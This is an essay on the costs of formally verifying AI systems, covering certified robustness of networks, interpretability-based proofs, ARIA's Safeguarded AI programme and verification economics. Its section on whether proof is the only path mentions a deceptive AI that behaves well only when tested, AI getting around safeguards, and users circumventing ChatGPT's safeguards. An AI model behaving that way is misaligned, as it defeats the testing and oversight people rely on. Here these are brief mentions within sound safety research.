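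Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves local robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows the usual practice of testing on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a radius of 2/255 or 8/255. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by up to 2, which people can't normally see. Ladner and colleagues give these results for networks prepared by Konstantin Kaulen, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

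| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

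Ordinary networks easily exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the smaller radius, certified training therefore at least triples the error rate on unaltered images, from under 5% to about 16%. With the larger radius, the error rate is 43%, more than eight times as high as an ordinary network's. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that the best results at 8/255 come from a different approach, based on Lipschitz bounds.

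In return, the developer gets protection against attackers, who can fool an ordinary network on almost any image by making a tiny change. A bank that reads cheques sent in by strangers might want that protection. A company that sorts its own holiday photographs wouldn't benefit from it, so it would probably choose the competitor with 95% accuracy.

The time limit also affects which network looks better. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but the tool ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images. If all of those images were robust, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower one.

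The Lipschitz approach avoids the search. The designer builds each layer so that it never moves two inputs further apart. The whole network then has the same property, however deep it is, so no score can change by more than the input does. If the winning class leads by 0.4, a change smaller than 0.2 can't overturn it. Checking this takes one run of the network and a subtraction. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes networks of this kind with billions of weights, so size alone doesn't prevent robustness guarantees. But the method works because the property is simple, and it offers no obvious way to prove that an answer is honest or that a payment is legitimate.

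### Ten thousand runs for one answer

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it never looks at the weights. It adds random noise to the input, runs the network, repeats this thousands of times and returns the class that wins most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winner's true share of the vote is at least *p*, then no change smaller than

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

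can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius here is ordinary straight-line distance, taken over all the input's numbers together. The guarantee applies to the vote, so the developer has to use the vote in place of the original network.

The computing burden comes from estimating *p*. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a typical setting, with noise of 0.5, 10,000 samples per image and a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. With the same noise and risk, even a unanimous vote among 100 samples would show only that *p* is at least 0.933, for a radius of 0.75. A unanimous vote among 10,000 gives 0.9993 and a radius of 1.6, so roughly doubling the radius takes 100 times the computing.

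Leike suggests measuring the tax by the extra computing an answer needs. By that measure, 10,000 runs instead of one is a tax of about 1,000,000%. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), certifying one ImageNet photograph took 53 seconds, compared with 80 seconds for older methods. At that speed, a service that certified a million photographs a day would need about 610 machines running around the clock. With a 0.1% risk of error per certificate, it could also issue up to 1,000 false certificates a day.

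Researchers are reducing this computing overhead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a direct calculation and is almost ten times as fast. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitute certificates that take less computation, but their guarantee holds on average over many inputs, not for each one. Even a tenfold reduction would leave an overhead of about 100,000%.

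The cost would be higher for large models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number of samples in the tens or hundreds of thousands. If a model's answer costs one cent, a certificate from 10,000 samples costs $100. The method would also need a way to sort free-form answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, before counting votes. Certification might be affordable for a rare decision about a large payment, but not for ordinary conversation.

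### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Training a network doesn't reveal why it works. Another line of research, mechanistic interpretability, tries to find out by studying how the network's weights produce its behaviour. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses such explanations to prove that small one-layer transformers are accurate at picking the largest number in a list.

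Suppose the list has four entries, each an integer from 0 to 63. A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64^4 lists, about 16.8 million, and gives the network's exact accuracy. This would be impractical for longer lists, since each extra entry multiplies the work by 64.

Now suppose someone works out how the network does it. One part, the attention head, gives more weight to larger numbers, and another part copies the most heavily weighted number to the output. A proof can then cover the two parts separately. Checking that larger numbers get more weight requires comparing only pairs of numbers, and there are just 4,096 pairs.

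A shorter proof usually establishes less. Suppose it shows that the network is right whenever the largest number in a list exceeds the second largest by at least two, but not whether the network is right when the difference is exactly one. Lists with a difference of one make up 6.1% of the total, and all of them have to be counted as possible errors. The proof therefore guarantees an accuracy of only 93.9%, even if the network is right 99.9% of the time. Examining those lists would raise the guaranteed accuracy but make the proof longer.

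*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to grade an explanation using this trade-off. A verifier program takes the network and the explanation, and returns the accuracy it can guarantee. A good explanation lets the verifier guarantee high accuracy with little computation, while a wrong one leads to a poor guarantee or saves no computation. Papers by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) use the same method.

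Zhang and colleagues similarly used their bounds to check two attention heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had labelled as detectors of repeated words. With a very small radius, they could show that one head kept its focus in all 60 test sentences, but they could show this for the other head in only one sentence.

Gross and colleagues call their main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for every weight, and the unexplained parts look like noise. In practice the noise mostly cancels out, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which every piece of it does as much harm as possible at the same time. The same problem loosens bounds in deep networks, and a model with a hundred layers would have far more unexplained parts than a model with one. Gross and colleagues also failed to shorten much of the proof about the copying step. They suggest that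 researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases, which would be easier to get but would no longer rule out the rare failure.

### What better AI provers would change

AI is already good at building neural network verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Claude Code to build one called Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 cases, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, with no recorded errors. On 60 cases from certified training, which ranged from easy to very hard, Vibecheck settled 33 and α,β-CROWN settled 38, so each left more than a third unsettled in the time allowed. AI quickly caught up with years of human work on these tools, but it made little progress on the problems they couldn't already solve.

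Better provers could find structure in networks that people have missed. The agents that verified the xv6 kernel could work on one function at a time because researchers had found suitable abstractions. If AI could find equally good abstractions inside a large network, proofs about it might become much shorter. Nobody knows whether such abstractions exist, and they may be less likely in a network than in a kernel, because programmers try to make kernels understandable while training rewards only the right output.

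Even a perfect prover couldn't supply a missing specification, or prove a property that the network doesn't have.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes leaving the network out of the finished product. A powerful network would learn how to do a task, and AI would then write out what it had learned as ordinary software with a proof. Verifying this software would be much easier than verifying the network. Tegmark conjectures that AI will be able to extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as it becomes more intelligent. The approach seems promising for tasks with a compact method, such as sorting or navigation. But for recognising a face or a suspicious invoice, there may be no program much simpler than the network, and the result would then be just as hard to specify.

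### After retraining

Each case in the competition concerns one network with fixed weights, so a developer who retrains the network has to redo every proof about it.

Redoing the proofs takes little human work because the tools run automatically. Rechecking all 186 ACAS Xu cases would take at most six hours on one machine, even if every case used its full time limit. For the wide CIFAR-10 network, the images that got no answer alone used more than 16 days of machine time. A company that retrained it every week could use several machines, but most of the money spent on them would go to images that got no answer. The company might also find that a property that held last week no longer does, and would have to train the network again.

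An explanation takes more work to replace, because if the new network solves the task in a different way, someone has to work out how before a compact proof is possible. A proof that covers a range of weights would help with small updates, and NNV, another tool in the competition, can already analyse small changes to the weights. Large updates would fall outside any such range.

Guarantees that come from the network's design take the least work to maintain. A Lipschitz network limits how fast its scores can change, and that limit holds however often its developer retrains it. The developer of an invoice checker could similarly require every weight through which the amount affects the fraud score to be zero or positive. Raising the amount could then never lower the score. The proof takes one line and still holds after retraining, though the restriction may reduce accuracy somewhat. It also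 wouldn't prevent a fraudster from sending an invoice for a small amount.

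## Guaranteed safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

Whether an AI's output does harm depends on conditions outside the computer. The same order to drain a battery may be sensible on a windy night and cause a blackout on a still one. A proof can't show that the order is safe unless it covers the power grid as well as the neural network, so the verified behaviour layer needs a mathematical model of the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Max Tegmark and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call systems with this kind of proof "guaranteed safe AI". A verifier checks the AI against a safety specification and the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

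### Checking a plan before anyone acts on it

A hypothetical island grid has a wind farm, a gas plant, an 8 megawatt-hour (MWh) battery, and a standby generator that needs 15 minutes to start. Every five minutes, an AI proposes how much of the battery's energy to sell. Nobody trusts the AI, which may be a neural network far too large to verify.

The specification is that the island never loses power. According to the world model, wind and gas together may fall up to 20 megawatts short of demand at any time, and the standby generator can cover that shortfall once it is running. Engineers also write a simple backup controller, which stops all sales, starts the generator and draws on the battery until the generator is running. Covering 20 megawatts for 15 minutes takes 5 MWh, so the backup works whenever the battery holds at least that much.

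Suppose the battery is full and the AI proposes to sell 1 MWh:

1. During the next five minutes, a shortfall of 20 megawatts could use up another 1.67 MWh.
2. At least 8 − 1 − 1.67 = 5.33 MWh would then remain.
3. That is more than 5 MWh, so the backup controller could still keep the power on if it had to take over. The verifier approves the sale, and this calculation is the certificate.

If the AI proposes to sell 2 MWh instead, as little as 4.33 MWh might remain. That would last 13 minutes, two minutes less than the generator needs. The verifier rejects the plan, and the backup controller takes over while the battery still holds enough. Every approved plan leaves a safe fallback for the next decision, so the power stays on as long as the world model is accurate, however bad the AI's proposals are. "At least 5 MWh at every decision" is an invariant like those in the kernel proofs, except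 that it describes a physical quantity.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) is the founding thesis of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed the programme at the time. The thesis describes an arrangement of this kind, in which the backup also takes over if the verifier runs out of time. A safe plan that is hard to check therefore gets the same treatment as a dangerous one.

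The programme's main plan was to certify a whole AI system before anyone switched it on. AI models of roughly human ability would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Other models would search for proofs. A training process would then adapt a more powerful AI until the proof search succeeded, using cases where the AI broke the specification as extra training examples. The certificate would state that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a set limit, whichever of the world model's possible starting conditions is the real one.

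### Putting harm into a formula

It is fairly easy to define a blackout. Dalrymple also gives an example of a much more general specification, which in words requires that

P(someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

To estimate this probability, an engineer could run the world model twice with the same weather and equipment failures, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. If a storm injures the same people in both runs, those injuries don't count against the AI. If an additional person is injured with the AI in control in 3 out of 100,000 such pairs of runs, the probability is 0.00003 and the AI passes.

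The formula counts only whether there is at least one victim, so an accident that harms one person counts the same as one that harms a thousand. Doing nothing is also a strange baseline for a grid controller, since a grid that nobody controls soon fails. The formula excludes people whom that failure would have harmed anyway, so the AI could harm many of them and still pass. Comparing the AI with the existing controller would solve this, but only if a reviewer noticed the problem. Someone also has to define "harmed" using quantities in the model, such as how many minutes a hospital goes without power.

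Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide, from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Handwritten rules about limited properties, which engineers already write for robots, drones and medical devices, are at Level 3. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. An approximate definition of harm may work well in ordinary conditions but fail once a capable AI searches for plans that satisfy it. The approach is therefore much closer to being usable for a power grid than for the AI products most people know.

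### The price of an inaccurate model

A software proof also relies on models, but a processor's published manual describes what to model, and no such manual exists for a country's supply of medicines. The team behind SAILS, an ARIA project on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library and mathematical models of its processes, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA doesn't say how many hours this took.

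The model also goes out of date even if the software hasn't changed. For example, each new set of rooftop solar panels changes the grid slightly, and Dalrymple lists keeping up with them as a separate task. If a grid model needed 100 changes a week and an expert spent 15 minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would cost about $103,000 a year at seL4's 2014 labour rate. The number of changes and the review time are guesses.

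Even a carefully reviewed model can be wrong, which weakens the guarantee. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan with a valid proof covering *n* steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

The island's controller makes 105,120 decisions a year. The last column of this table shows how long engineers would have to watch the grid without seeing an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was no higher than the rate in the first column.

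| Chance of a model error per decision | Chance of a year without one | Error-free observation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% | 3.4 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 28.5 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.99% | 28,500 years |

Observation alone therefore can't justify a strong guarantee that lasts a year. Engineers can also use physical limits, such as the fact that a failure at the gas plant can't remove more power than the plant produces. These limits are more dependable, but they are often much looser than what usually happens, which costs money. On the island, the battery must always hold enough for 20 minutes of the worst shortfall, which covers five minutes until the next decision and 15 for the generator to start.

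| Worst shortfall in the world model | Energy kept in reserve | Energy the AI can sell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 3.33 MWh | 4.67 MWh |
| 20 megawatts | 6.67 MWh | 1.33 MWh |
| 24 megawatts | 8 MWh | none |

If the engineers can't rule out a shortfall of 24 megawatts, the verifier will block every sale to keep the AI from causing a blackout. A competitor without a verifier could sell all 8 MWh, and on most days this wouldn't cause a blackout. Simpler proofs wouldn't recover the lost performance, because the calculation already takes only a few lines. AI could reduce the loss by helping engineers build a more accurate model.

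Kernel projects did not have these costs, and hardly any of the costs have published figures. ARIA's two programme theses do not estimate the cost of building a world model, updating it, bounding its error or defining harm. The first thesis gives a figure for lost performance, but that figure is an assumption in a model of competition between AI developers.

### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, went further in a 2023 paper, arguing that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. They reasoned that a sufficiently intelligent AI might get around any other safeguard but could not make a false theorem true. Dalrymple and colleagues cite that paper for their most ambitious kind of world model, which comes with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. They expect this to require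 immense computation.

Their own case against relying on tests is more practical. OpenAI evaluated the model behind ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

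This is good evidence that tests alone can't rule out rare failures, but it doesn't show that proof is the only alternative. Engineers made bridges safe with calculations and generous margins, without machine-checked proofs. If most of the risk comes from what the world model leaves out, even an excellent proof may not make the system much safer.

In a 2024 critique on the forum LessWrong, Andrew Dickson focused on the model. Dickson expected proofs about the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods. Many of the most worrying threats, such as those involving biology, seemed too complex to model, and nobody could measure their starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson also doubted that someone who received such a proof could rely on it alone. The recipient of a verified program can recheck its proof on any computer, but a proof about a machine is useful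 only if someone keeps inspecting the machine.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the objection that the world is too complex. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee gets weaker where knowledge is poor. This is an honest answer, but on the island the weaker guarantee also stops the AI from selling anything.

They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this would be impossible in a world nobody could model. However, an attacker needs to predict only the plan it means to use, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that people can't read, and a model that people can't audit is a much less useful basis for a guarantee.

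The most persuasive reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. A company that tests its AI for a month and then releases it is assuming that next month's users will resemble the testers. A written assumption may still be false, but critics can challenge it and engineers can monitor whether it holds while the system runs. On the island, for example, an alarm could go off as soon as the shortfall passed 20 megawatts.

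People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything people might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. A model of a power grid, for example, could allow each household to use any amount of power up to the limit of its connection. That would be very safe, but the controller would have to keep an enormous reserve in case every household switched everything on at once. For an AI that talks to people, the list would have to include everything a person might do after reading its answer.

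A verifier can sometimes avoid a difficult proof by checking each action separately. For example, it may be hopeless to prove that a power grid's software has no security holes. It is easier to allow only a short list of ordinary commands and prove that those are harmless. The AI then can't use any unusual command, including the helpful ones.

### Why guarantees might earn money

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was meant to find out whether guaranteed safe AI could work commercially. ARIA committed £59 million, and work began in mid-2024. Dalrymple set out to disprove three common claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI proven to meet such a specification couldn't compete, and that even if it could, businesses would adopt ordinary AI instead.

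The programme was to end by demonstrating, in at least one narrow field, an AI that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. The application would have to be worth billions of pounds once fully deployed. Candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, improving clinical trials and directing the radio beams of 5G networks. Dalrymple wanted problems that experts understood in principle but found too complex in practice, and that had existing methods to compare against.

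The commercial argument was that AI is hardly used in these fields because it isn't reliable enough. Dalrymple contrasted them with entertainment, advertising and sales, where an occasional mistake matters less. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, from one of the programme's grid projects, similarly says that a lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting a promising method in which many AI agents learn to coordinate.

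Britain's grid operator spends more than £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. Operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is available. If a certified AI cut balancing costs by 5%, it would save £150 million a year, about two and a half times the ARIA programme's entire budget.

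In such a market, verified AI competes mainly with the operator's current methods, because the operator won't install unverified AI. It could cost several times as much to build as an ordinary AI and still pay for itself. The island's AI can sell only 1.33 MWh out of 8, which is less than a reckless competitor would sell but more than a cautious operator, who never sells anything. This advantage would disappear if operators and regulators came to accept unverified AI based on tests and human supervision.

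In an appendix to the thesis, Dalrymple also modelled a race to build advanced AI between two competitors, which could be companies or countries. Each chooses between safe designs and mainstream ones. Dalrymple assumes that safe designs earn 16.9% as much as mainstream AI for ten years, after which the restriction ends. The chance of a catastrophic accident is 0.6% with safe designs and 50% with mainstream ones, and a safe developer has a 5% chance of winning a race against a mainstream one. The table shows the expected result for the first developer, where 1 means winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident, and 0 means an accident.

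| First developer's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A developer does better with safe designs if it expects its rival to choose them, and with mainstream AI if it expects the opposite. So if the two trusted each other, even an 83% loss for ten years could be bearable, partly because most of the value in this model comes after those ten years.

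None of these inputs was measured, and the result depends heavily on the 50% figure. By the same formulas, if the developers thought mainstream AI had less than about a 34% chance of causing an accident, each would do better by abandoning safe designs, even if it were sure the other would keep using them. Developers who disagree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether to keep the agreement.

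### What ARIA dropped

The part of the programme meant to test competitiveness never got past its preparatory stage. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single institution to develop the machine learning. The goal was a controller that, in simulation, had verified safety limits and outperformed uncertified controllers. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explains that ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Ordinary AI models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than at the start, and ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

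That may well have been a sensible use of public money, since a specialised model could have been obsolete before it was finished. But the experiment would have compared certified and uncertified AI on the same task, which is needed to measure the tax at this layer. The claim that certified AI can't compete is still neither proved nor disproved.

ARIA then scaled back the industrial demonstrations. Nine research teams were working on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had planned a second phase for the physical applications but cancelled it in 2026. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extending a few.

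ARIA says the demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to release powerful AI than through a general-purpose chat service. That made sense only if developers might still hold back their riskiest models, and ARIA concluded that it was already too late to expect this.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a similar reason in the programme's new thesis of May 2026. The original aim was an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks it. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that this consensus is now less likely to come in time. The programme, which ends in 2027, therefore concentrates on making society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. Grids, supply chains and medical devices remain possible later applications.

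ARIA funded 22 theoretical projects to develop a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and certificates. The intended result is a single definition about as long as a dissertation. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven as closed and at least eleven as still active. ARIA also moved the £18 million into tools that AI agents can use to write and check models and proofs. The supply-chain team was working with industrial partners to build and test products, but it has so far reported only interviews, models and a list of promising uses. ARIA has not reported a certified AI controlling a grid, a supply chain or a clinical trial.

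Most of the new money for applications goes to software. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include the code on millions of Android devices. According to ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the teams will work in eight-week sprints so that they can raise their ambitions as AI improves. A separate team will try to break into the results.

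The projects average £2.75 million, many times the roughly $193,000 estimated for the xv6 proof. Much of the difference probably pays for work that a research proof leaves out, such as building production software and getting people to use it.

At least one of the eight projects aims to contain AI agents. That work belongs to the verified software layer, because a proof about a container requires modelling the computer but not the economy or the people in it.

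## The tax at each layer, and whether it decides competition

A container for AI agents belongs to the verified software layer, the only layer with enough published costs to estimate the tax reasonably well. The main cases are below, with one small-network case for comparison. Asterisks mark estimates.

| Project | What the proof covers | Size | People's time | Machine cost | Repair | What users still trust |
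|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | C code follows a full specification | 8,700 lines of C | 20.5 person-years | Very little | 2 days to 1 person-year per change | Compiler (until a later proof), assembly, start-up code, hardware |
| Amazon's s2n | Selected functions compute the right result | Part of a library | 14 months | Not published | 3 manual updates in 956 runs | Untested message lengths, the TLS standard |
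| xv6 (2026) | Kernel keeps its invariants; some console output is right | 6,600 lines of C and assembly | 0.56 person-years* | $115,000* | Median 35 minutes of agent time | 4,600 lines of definitions, 21,000-line processor model |
| SafeJIT (2026) | JavaScript engine never crashes | 6,476 lines of C | 29 days* | $4,000* | Not published | Models of processors and operating system |
| 123 libraries (2026) | Fuzz tests never fail | 18,000 instructions in one program | 7 days per library* | $5,000–43,000 per program* | Not published | The tests, models of processor and Linux |
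| Signal (2026) | Ten security theorems | 140,000 instructions* | 0.8 person-years* | $52,000–455,000* | Not published | 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, basic encryption |
| ACAS Xu networks | Ten rules about advisories | 45 networks of 300 neurons | Not published | Under 6 machine-hours | Rerun the check | The verification tool, exact arithmetic |

The human work required has fallen from 20 person-years to less than one, though the proofs guarantee different things. Data is most limited on repairing proofs, because nobody has yet had to keep one of the 2026 software proofs valid for several years.

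### An estimate for the software layer

Suppose a company writes a 10,000-line program that confines an AI agent and enforces rules on what it may do. The company changes the program every week for five years, or 260 times. At seL4's rate of $35 a line, the initial program costs $350,000. If each change takes one working day at $632, the five-year total is $514,000.

The low estimate assumes that the proof takes as little work as SafeJIT's and that the rules seldom change. The high estimate assumes that the proof takes as much work as the top of the range for xv6 and that every release requires new decisions about the rules.

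| Extra cost over five years | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specification | $6,300 | $69,500 | Ten days, or half a person-year as for seL4 |
| First proof | $23,000 | $550,000 | $2.30 or $55 per line |
| Repairs | $19,500 | $338,000 | $75 or $1,300 per change |
| Specification changes | $20,500 | $985,000 | One hour a week, or three people for two days |
| Slower running | $0 | $50,000 | None, or 20% of a $50,000 annual server bill |
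| Delay | $0 | $100,000 | None, or four weeks at $25,000 of lost profit a week |
| Losses avoided | $0 | $0 | Users bear them all |
| Total | $69,300 | $2,092,000 | |
| Tax | 13% | 407% | |

The figures for the server bill and the lost profit are invented. The prices per line include some time researchers spent on specifications, so the table may count a little of that work twice.

Almost half of the high estimate is the cost of having people decide what the specification should require. If the rules stayed as stable as in the low case, the high tax would fall to about 219%. A container's rules probably change less often than the features of the AI product inside it, so a developer could reasonably hope to stay below that figure.

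The estimate doesn't carry over to large programs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* scales seL4's 20 person-years by the square of a program's length. Even if AI made the work ten times faster, a 100,000-line program would take 200 person-years. At seL4's 2014 labour rate, that would cost about $28 million, or $278 per line, which is five times the high estimate for a first proof. The essay predicted that AI would speed verification up by 3 to 10 times over the next few years, and the xv6 proof may already have exceeded that. But nobody has tested whether effort grows with the square of length when agents verify a large program from start to finish.

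For components that somebody else has verified, the tax can be zero or negative, as it was for Firefox's encryption and MTU's compiler.

### Networks and the outside world

The machine cost of verifying small networks with clear rules is trivial. Rechecking the ACAS Xu networks every week for five years would take at most 1,560 machine-hours, or about $3,100 at an assumed $2 an hour. But some of the networks break the rules, and the cost of fixing them is unknown.

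For image classifiers, most of the tax is lost accuracy. Certified training raised the error rate on small photographs from under 5% to about 16%. If each mistake costs a company $1, the extra errors add at least $110,000 per million images. With randomized smoothing, most of the tax is extra computing. For a large language model, the tax on a property such as honesty can't be measured yet, because nobody knows how to state the property formally or prove it.

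The tax on verified behaviour could be anything from negative to prohibitive, so a single figure would be misleading. The AI that runs the island battery loses between 42% and 100% of its possible sales, depending on how much the engineers know about the grid, but a cautious operator would sell nothing. These losses exclude the cost of building and updating the world model, for which there are no published figures.

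### When proofs are nearly free

Proofs written by hand took about ten times as much work as the programs they verified. That was true of seL4, and Theorem estimates that its textbook translation would have taken three person-months to write by hand and another 2.5 person-years to verify. With AI, people spent about two days on the whole job.

A fast proof can still be expensive. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* compares the 17 hours OpenAI took to check its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean with an estimated 132,800 hours of human labour, and concludes that the cost fell by four orders of magnitude. But the 17 hours are elapsed time, and a reader's comment below the post puts the cost of computing at $1 million or $2 million, without giving a source. If that is right, the saving would be only five- to tenfold, since the human labour would have cost about $10.5 million at seL4's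 labour rate. The labour estimate is also rough, because it assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long as a page of an undergraduate textbook.

Suppose proofs nevertheless become a hundred times cheaper than seL4's. For the same 10,000-line program, assume half a person-year for the first specification and one expert-day of decisions and review per release. Checking the proof takes 81 minutes per release, as it does for xv6, on a machine that costs $1.50 an hour. The delay costs $100,000 in every column, although writing proofs by hand would take much longer. The middle and right columns differ only in how much AI reduces the price of code.

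| Five-year cost | People do everything | Cheap proofs, code at half price | Cheap proofs, code at a twentieth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | $514,000 | $257,000 | $25,700 |
| Proofs and repairs | $3,950,000 | $39,500 | $39,500 |
| Specification and review | $234,000 | $234,000 | $234,000 |
| Checking | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Delay | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Extra cost of verification | $4,284,500 | $374,000 | $374,000 |
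| Tax | 834% | 146% | 1,455% |

Verification gets 91% cheaper in both AI cases. The tax falls to 146% if the price of code only halves, but rises to 1,455% if code falls to a twentieth of its original price. The tax rises whenever code falls below about 9% of its original price. Even if proofs were free, $334,500 of other costs would remain.

The right-hand column is plausible for some software. An agent wrote the first version of SafeJIT's engine in under two hours. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes a faster job, but that kernel could only start up and test itself, and it needed several more days of work to do much else.

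Human work on specification may also cost less as AI writes more of the drafts, but people have so far kept the final decisions. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents wrote proofs about a decompression library over 1,595 sessions, but people approved every change to the models and specifications.

The cost of verification relative to the product's revenue usually matters more for competition than its cost relative to the price of the code. If the product around this program earns $50 million over the five years, verifying the program by hand would cost 8.6% of that, and verifying it with AI would cost 0.75%. Leike guessed that a 10% cost disadvantage might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers, and 0.75% is far below that. A company could easily afford it, even though the tax on the program itself had nearly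 doubled.

The ratio would matter in a market for small, cheap programs. A competitor could release 15 unverified programs for the price of one verified program, and customers might prefer having more programs to choose from.

### Who would pay?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make verification mainstream, because proofs would become cheaper than the bugs they prevent. He also argued that a company could skip reviewing AI-written code if the AI proved it correct. By November 2026, Keles thought verification had gone mainstream, citing the number of start-ups and the interest among leading developers of AI coding tools. But interest is weaker evidence than spending. AI companies produced several of the largest proofs of 2026 partly to demonstrate their models, and the libraries' maintainers didn't have to pay for them.

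Verifying the xv6 kernel saves little on code review. At 100 lines an hour, reading the kernel would cost about $5,200 in labour. Reading the 4,600 lines of definitions behind its theorem would cost $3,600, which saves $1,600 if someone else has already reviewed the 21,000-line processor model. The proof is still much better than a review, since proving the theorem exposed bugs in a kernel that people had been studying for years. A long program with a short specification would save far more reading.

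Kleppmann's condition also depends on how much of the loss from software failures falls on the developer. Suppose verification costs $374,000, as in the example. If the developer bears 1% of the losses from bugs, verification pays for itself only if it prevents more than $37.4 million of losses in total. If the developer bears half, that threshold falls to $748,000.

Blockchain companies bear more of these losses than most, because a bug can stop the whole network. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. Without that property, block processing could abort. The proof covers the company's model of the system and took four person-weeks in July 2025, or about $12,600 at seL4's labour rate. Category Labs now thinks it might take less than one person-week. Verification is an easy decision for a company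 that faces a large loss and can get a proof for so little money.

A company with less at stake might choose a cheaper option, such as using AI to look for logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of doing this with language models and found that the simplest methods worked best. An unverified competitor can therefore improve its software without a proof project, and verification can only prevent the losses that remain. If AI bug-hunting prevents 80% of a $1 million loss, a proof can save at most another $200,000.

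By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects but knew of patches for only 629, or 12%. Projects may have patched some of the others without Anthropic knowing. Attackers can use similar models to find unpatched bugs, so these bugs probably make unverified software more expensive to own than it used to be.

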